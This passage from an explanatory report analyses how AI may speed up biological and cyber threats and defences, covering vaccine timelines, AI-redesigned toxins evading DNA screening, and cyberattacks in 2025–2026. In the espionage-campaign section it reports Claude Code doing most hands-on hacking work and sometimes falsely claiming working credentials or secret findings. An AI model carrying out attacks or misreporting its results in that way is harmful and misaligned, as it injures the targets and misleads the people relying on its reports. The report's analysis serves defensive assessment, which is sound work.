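| Give the first trial dose | March 16 | 63 |
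| Start the large trial | July 27 | 133 |
| Get the first result from the large trial | November 16 | 112 |
| Receive US emergency authorization | December 18 | 32 |

A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days at most. Researchers spent much of the remaining time waiting for the volunteers' bodies to respond. In the large trial, volunteers received a second dose four weeks after the first. The main result counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute a case in the first 42 days after the first dose.

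The trial then had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. The wait depends mostly on the placebo group, the volunteers who receive a dummy injection:

months of waiting = cases needed in the placebo group / (people in the placebo group × share who fall ill each month)

Moderna's first result came after 95 cases, 90 of them in a placebo group of about 15,000. If 0.3 percent of that group fell ill each month, that would be 45 cases a month, and reaching 90 would take two months. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve that time. A model could also shorten it by predicting where the disease will spread next, so that organizers can recruit volunteers there.

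Regulators can save much more time when they can rely on earlier trials. When Moderna adapted its vaccine to the Omicron variant, approval took only nine weeks, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development, hopes that data from one vaccine can similarly support others made with the same technology. But researchers have to collect those data before the outbreak. The Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026) reported that the 100-day target was still out of reach in many areas and that investment was falling.

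An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested the target later that year. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on May 17. A hundred days later, cases were still rising and two vaccines were in the first stage of human trials, but regulators had authorized neither. The first volunteers had received one vaccine within 12 weeks and the other, made by Moderna, within 13.

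Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine had reached its first volunteer about nine weeks after the virus's sequence was published, or 11 weeks after the first report to WHO. So six more years of progress in AI hadn't visibly shortened this stage. The comparison is rough, because the viruses were different and the Bundibugyo outbreak was in a conflict region.

CEPI attributes the time saved in 2026 to existing vaccine technologies, earlier research on related viruses, and networks of laboratories that it activated within three days. It doesn't credit AI, although AI may have helped in ways it doesn't mention. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses in two weeks once it had the materials. Laboratories had tests and blood samples from survivors but had to wait for transport and cross-border agreements before they could use them. Capacity for animal testing was also limited at first. Designing the vaccine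 faster wouldn't have removed any of these delays.

Even after a vaccine is authorized, most people have to wait for it. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations outside trials, almost 60 percent of the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

### An update for DNA screening

Many companies that make DNA to order for laboratories use screening programs to check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin. These programs are one biological defense that can be updated like ordinary software. In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI could redesign a toxic protein so that the programs no longer detected it.

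In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on computers, without making any of the proteins. They created about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

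eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one program had flagged only about 23 percent of the redesigned versions. After most of the programs' makers released updates, the average rose to 72 percent. For the versions that a computer analysis judged most likely to work, the average after the updates was 97 percent. That is the better guide to the remaining danger, because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But the analysis could be wrong about which versions work. The 23 percent also comes from a single program, so the average improvement was probably smaller than the jump from 23 to 72 percent suggests.

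The team treated the problem as a zero-day that it had found before any attacker did. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, it borrowed procedures from the emergency teams that handle software flaws, and Horvitz imagined screening programs that would receive regular updates, as Windows does. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team took ten months to develop the fix and distribute it to DNA companies worldwide. That is more than three times the usual 90-day limit for software flaws, but the team kept the flaw secret in the meantime. The fix also took much less time than a new vaccine would, because nobody had to test it in people.

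*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test of the updated programs. Two of the four did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be able to make a working protein that looks different enough to escape the updated programs. If design tools gain that ability, programs that look for similar sequences will fail. Defenders would then need programs that predict what a protein does, and none is ready for use.

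An update has no effect at a company that doesn't screen its orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) reports that few companies have adopted full screening and that cost is a major barrier. Full screening includes checking whether a customer has a legitimate reason for a flagged order. AI might make these checks cheaper, but a company would still save money by skipping them, while other people bore the risk. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a basic test in which every screening program caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences. Getting more companies to screen would therefore probably help more against ordinary threats than improving the programs.

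### Defenses that work before anyone identifies the threat

Vaccines and DNA screening both depend on knowing something about the pathogen. Cleaner indoor air and protective masks can work against one that nobody has identified yet. They lower the number of people whom each infected person infects, which epidemiologists call R. If an outbreak starts with one person,

new infections in round n = R^n

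Suppose R is 2 and each round takes five days, so there are 20 rounds in 100 days. Air cleaning prevents 60 percent of infections in the buildings that have it.

| Case | R | New infections in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No air cleaning, vaccine on day 100 | 2 | About 1,050,000 |
| No air cleaning, vaccine on day 50 | 2 | About 1,000 |
| Air cleaning where half of infections happen, vaccine on day 100 | 1.4 | About 840 |
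| Air cleaning where a tenth of infections happen, vaccine on day 100 | 1.88 | About 300,000 |

In this example, widespread air cleaning does slightly more than getting the vaccine 50 days sooner. Real outbreaks grow less steadily, because people change their behavior and survivors become immune. Air cleaning also helps only against airborne diseases. It would do little against Bundibugyo virus, which spreads through contact with body fluids.

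The last two rows use the same equipment but differ in how many buildings have it. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps already exist, so installation limits this defense more than research does. AI might make the equipment cheaper or find the rooms where it would help most. But the owner of each school or office still has to buy, install and maintain it, and many of the benefits go to people who never enter the building. Masks are easier to distribute, but a hospital needs to stock them before an outbreak, when demand from everyone else is still low.

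Research matters more for drugs that work against many viruses, another defense that Bengio and colleagues list. AI could help find candidate drugs, and developers could run the first safety trials before an outbreak, when a delay would lead to fewer deaths. Preparation may also discourage attacks. Axios reports that RAND's 2026 plan treats public health preparedness as deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain when an outbreak is likely to stay small. Preparedness would then lower both L and N in the formula for expected harm.

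Broad monitoring can gain more from AI, because a model can compare records from many hospitals, farms and sewage samples for signs of an unknown disease. Detection has already become faster. CEPI estimates that the delay between the first case and the first report to WHO fell from three months in the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak to one month for Covid-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo in 2026. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak after 14 days instead of 30 cuts the number of new infections per day at the start of the response to about one-ninth. A model can shorten the analysis, but someone still has to take the samples and get them to a laboratory.

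## Compare the estimate with the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Attackers break into computer systems every day, so an analyst who has worked through the earlier steps for one country's hospitals can compare the estimate with what attackers did. Engineered outbreaks are too rare for this kind of check.

### Write the prediction down first

Almost any news of attacks can seem to confirm an estimate afterwards, so the analyst should write down in advance what the estimate predicts and by when. For late 2026, the earlier steps suggest that attackers will make many more attempts, mostly using flaws that already have fixes. They also suggest that some attacks will come within days of a fix, and that small organizations and slow patchers will make up a larger share of the victims. Total damage is harder to predict, because attackers still have work to do on each victim after breaking in.

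Each new piece of evidence changes the odds that the judgment is right:

odds after = odds before × chance of the evidence if the judgment is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong

Suppose the analyst starts with a 50 percent chance that attackers are gaining, and reports of break-ins then rise fivefold. If such a rise had a 60 percent chance if attackers were gaining and a 15 percent chance if they weren't, the odds that they are gaining become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent. News of a million failed attempts on a famous flaw hardly changes the odds, because those attempts were likely either way.

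The analyst can apply the formula repeatedly only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Three independent warnings from different agencies, each tripling the odds, would raise even odds to 27 to 1 (a probability of 96 percent). If the three agencies were describing the same attacks, the odds should rise only to 3 to 1 (75 percent).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

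If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns, provided nothing else limited them. That would raise the number of attempts (N) in the formula for expected harm. But a model that performs 80 to 90 percent of the actions may not do that share of the work, since it can send thousands of trivial requests while a person spends a day deciding what to do next.

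Security researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic published few of the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, so outsiders couldn't check its claims. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, questioned how the attackers got so much more useful work out of the model than other people could. The attackers relied mostly on common, freely available tools, and critics compared the AI to earlier software that made hacking easier without transforming it. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

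The case is good evidence that a capable group will hand much of an operation to a model. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organizations the group would have broken into without the model, so the case is poor evidence that the model raised the chance of success (p).

Anthropic could see this campaign only because the group used a closed model. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, there might have been no report. The public record therefore overstates how much attackers rely on closed models. Attackers who use open-weight models appear in it mainly when they are careless, like the one behind the PaperCut campaign, who left files exposed.

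### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large share of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers disclosed two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, and released patches.

CJ Moses, who publishes Amazon's findings about attackers, reported that one of the company's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before they were disclosed. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. The information might have leaked from the people preparing the patch, or someone might have found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would matter to an estimate, but one attempt on a decoy isn't enough to determine which explanation is right or whether AI was involved.

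Attempts grew very quickly after the disclosure. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan hadn't seen one succeed. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) also reports 209,276 attempts over the first week and only two confirmed successes, both against GreyNoise's own test servers.

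| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon's decoy records an attempt |
| 21 | PHP's maintainers disclose the flaws and release patches |
| 22 | Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts; officials in three countries know of no success |
| 26 | CISA adds the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 28 | GreyNoise records the first successes on its test servers |

Two successes in 209,276 attempts is about one in 100,000, but p for a vulnerable website could be much higher. Many of the attempts may have hit servers without the flaws or come from people whose exploits didn't work. Both successes came from one of the 414 addresses that GreyNoise had seen attacking. A capable attacker may succeed often while hundreds of others always fail, so the average over all of them could be far below the capable attacker's success rate.

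Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers with ties to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also describes exploitation, but not the mass break-ins that many people had feared.

This record partly contradicts the prediction that working attacks follow a fix within hours. Thomas Caspers, vice president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said that officials planning for the release had expected attackers to move much faster. One security startup built an exploit in less than a day, so the skill existed, but widespread use didn't follow at once. Defenders also had unusually good warning of PHP2Shell. Government agencies had prepared for the release, and the publicity gave website owners a strong reason to patch that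 day. Defenders wouldn't get that preparation or publicity for an obscure flaw in a hospital's document program.

Defense also caused losses when Japanese banks and airlines took services offline while they dealt with the flaws. An estimate of total harm should include these losses, although neither a count of break-ins nor H = N × p × L does.

The final number of victims may be much higher than the number known in October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) points out that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so attackers will have N-days to use for a long time. The recorded date of the first attack may change too. When the makers of cPanel, a program for managing websites, announced a flaw on April 28, 2026, hosting companies assumed that attackers had only just found it. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone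 knew* (2026) reports that one company later traced attempts to exploit it back to February 23.

An attack that comes before a flaw is disclosed also doesn't prove that AI has changed anything. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how the same network of decoys detected attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw in 2025, before the flaw was disclosed.

### Official warnings since September

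On November 24, 2026, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in, originally written for companies to test their own defenses. They ran it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. According to the NCSC, the agents searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But the NCSC also said that they used no new weaknesses and were noisy enough to detect easily, and that ordinary good security practice could have stopped them in nearly every case. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

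The NCSC had made a similar prediction, that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Events have gone in that direction, but the NCSC didn't specify how large the increase would be, so even a small one would have confirmed the forecast. An analyst can make a forecast easier to prove wrong by adding a number, for example by predicting that monthly attacks on unpatched hospital systems will at least double by June 2027.

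The FBI issued a related warning on December 5. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says that since at least October, attackers have used AI against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the attackers, and quotes CISA as saying it has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

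These warnings aren't independent. The FBI and the NCSC both single out ARTEX, the most prominent attack program, and Amazon's decoys recorded criminals using it between October 3 and November 5. The three reports should count as stronger evidence than one, since each organization saw separate attacks, but as weaker evidence than three unrelated discoveries.

The timing fits the spread of strong open-weight models, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in late August. It also fits the spread of ARTEX, which can run on other models. To separate these two explanations, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used.

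### What Japan's breach reports show

Japan has published some of the most detailed figures for the same period. Companies there must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The table shows monthly counts from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) and daily averages calculated from those counts.

| Month in 2026 | Reports of unauthorized access | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
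|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The total of 2,094 was already well above the 1,256 reports from the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). PHP2Shell can't explain the jump in October, because the count ends five days before PHP2Shell was disclosed.

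Better detection could explain some of it. If companies detect and report only a fraction of break-ins,

reports = break-ins × share that companies detect and report

If the number of break-ins didn't change, a fivefold rise in reports would mean that the share of break-ins companies reported also rose fivefold. Since that share can't exceed 100 percent, companies must have reported at most a fifth of break-ins in September. That is possible, but a one-time search of old records is more plausible than such a large change in reporting within weeks. If alarming news led hundreds of companies to check their records in October, they might have discovered several months of break-ins at once.

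Some breaches may also be counted twice, because a company and the contractor that holds its customers' data may both report the same break-in. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a November 13 attack on one Japanese service provider led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If all of them filed reports, the attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April 1 to October 16. The article also cites a private survey that found 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at such providers. Until the summer, these providers had fewer than ten breaches a month.

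Each of those breaches is real for the company affected, so the number of reports may be a fair guide to how many organizations suffer harm. But it may also greatly overstate how many attacks succeeded, so an analyst who used it to estimate p would be misled.

The best-known figure from Japan, 260 million people affected, has similar problems. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that it can be twice the population because it counts many people more than once. The figure also leaves out financial and telecom companies, so the number of records stolen may be higher.

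The figures also don't show how much AI contributed. *Double Trouble* begins by describing many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but it later says AI is "thought" to have helped, and it gives no count. The steady rise from July and the number of very large breaches in October suggest attackers really did do more damage, but the reports alone aren't enough to tell how much more.

### Counts that move apart

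By mid-November 2026, the public records contained more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the 48,172 that Qualys counted for 2025. VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 percent, which means the number they exploited also roughly doubled. At that rate, attackers exploited about 670 of the 2025 flaws and about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws.

If attackers had ignored all the additional flaws, the share would have fallen to about 0.7 percent. The final share for 2026 could also be higher than 1.4 percent, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the fall.

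Twice as many exploited flaws doesn't mean twice as many victims. PHP2Shell and the PaperCut campaign each add two flaws to the count, but the PaperCut campaign reached 395 organizations. This may be why the NCSC seemed to see something different. On November 3, three weeks before the NCSC reported the marked rise, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements could both be true if AI agents were mostly attacking old weaknesses, because attacks would then rise without any increase in the use of newly found flaws.

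Incidents can also become more severe without becoming more numerous. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Requests for its help stayed level over the same period, according to Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. Anyone following only the total would have missed the rise in the worst attacks. That rise came before the strongest models existed, so a similar one in 2026 wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

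The choice of period can reverse a trend. NCC Group (2026) counted 775 ransomware attacks in March 2026, 22 percent more than in February, but the total for the first quarter was 3 percent lower than for the previous quarter. Time-to-exploit averages can also mislead, because they mix zero-days with N-days.

Comparing two groups of organizations can remove some of these errors. Suppose reported break-ins per 10,000 hospitals rise from 20 a year to 30 among those that patch quickly, and from 40 to 120 among those that patch slowly. Better detection and a general increase in crime should affect both groups about equally, raising the slow group's number by half, to 60. Faster exploitation of known flaws is an obvious explanation for the other 60 break-ins. The comparison fails if some other difference between the groups changed during the year, for instance if only the slow hospitals began using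 a supplier that attackers then broke into.

### How observers read the record

The National Academies predict that attackers will gain in the near term and that defenders may gain later. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues more broadly that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The attacks since September fit the near-term prediction. It would count as evidence against that prediction if strong models kept spreading to attackers for a year while losses at comparable organizations stayed level or fell.

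The second part is harder to test because it has no date. Researchers could set one by choosing programs that companies have scanned with the best models since 2026 and following them until 2029. If attackers then find as many serious flaws in those programs as before, the hope that defenders will eventually gain looks much weaker.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, has reconsidered his position on them. The argument for doing so is that no company can withdraw an open model once criminals start using it, and both the NCSC's warning and the PaperCut campaign show criminals using them. But attackers can also use commercial services. The espionage group used Claude, and Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal with little skill who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Restricting open models would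 achieve much less than critics of open models hope if investigators found that most AI-assisted attackers use closed models through stolen or resold accounts. If attacks rose sharply after each strong open release, and investigators traced them to that model, the case for restrictions would be much stronger.

Others emphasize that attackers still rely on old flaws, stolen passwords and badly configured equipment. The NCSC's findings support this view, as does Amazon's account of a Russian state group that turned to misconfigured devices and used software flaws less often. State groups can presumably build exploits when they need to, so the shift suggests that easier routes are still open.

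The evidence on passwords supports this view less. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's finding that exploited flaws rose from 20 to 31 percent of breaches in a year, overtaking stolen login details as the most common way in. The view would be wrong if a growing share of break-ins began with unknown flaws at organizations that had installed every patch and protected every login.

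Attackers could still gain a lot if this view is right, because an AI agent that tries one old flaw against a million systems can do great harm without discovering anything. Whether the flaws are old or new matters mainly for choosing defenses. A hospital worried about old flaws should patch faster, while one worried about new flaws also needs isolation and backups.

Attackers' reliance on old weaknesses may also be temporary. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models recently completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC responded on December 1 by calling this a significant step up in ability. Attackers using open-weight models probably don't have that ability yet, so we can't tell from the attacks of 2026 what will happen once they do.

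### Indicators to track

| Indicator | Source | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exploited flaws | VulnCheck, CISA | Counts a flaw once, whether it has one victim or thousands |
| Attempts on decoy systems | GreyNoise, Amazon | Counts many failures and misses attacks on chosen targets |
| Reported breaches per day | Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission | Rises with better detection; one attack can produce many reports |
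| Nationally significant attacks | NCSC annual reviews | Covers only attacks the agency learns about |
| Ransomware attacks per quarter | NCC Group | Likely to miss victims who pay quietly |
| Share of breaches that begin with a flaw | Verizon | Can rise because other routes become less common |
| Time to install fixes for exploited flaws | Qualys, Verizon | Leaves out organizations that nobody measures, which may be the slowest |
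| AI model that the attacker used | AI companies, incident investigators | Attackers who run open-weight models privately are harder to see |
| Loss per victim | Insurance claims, company accounts | Appears months late and leaves out many small or uninsured victims |
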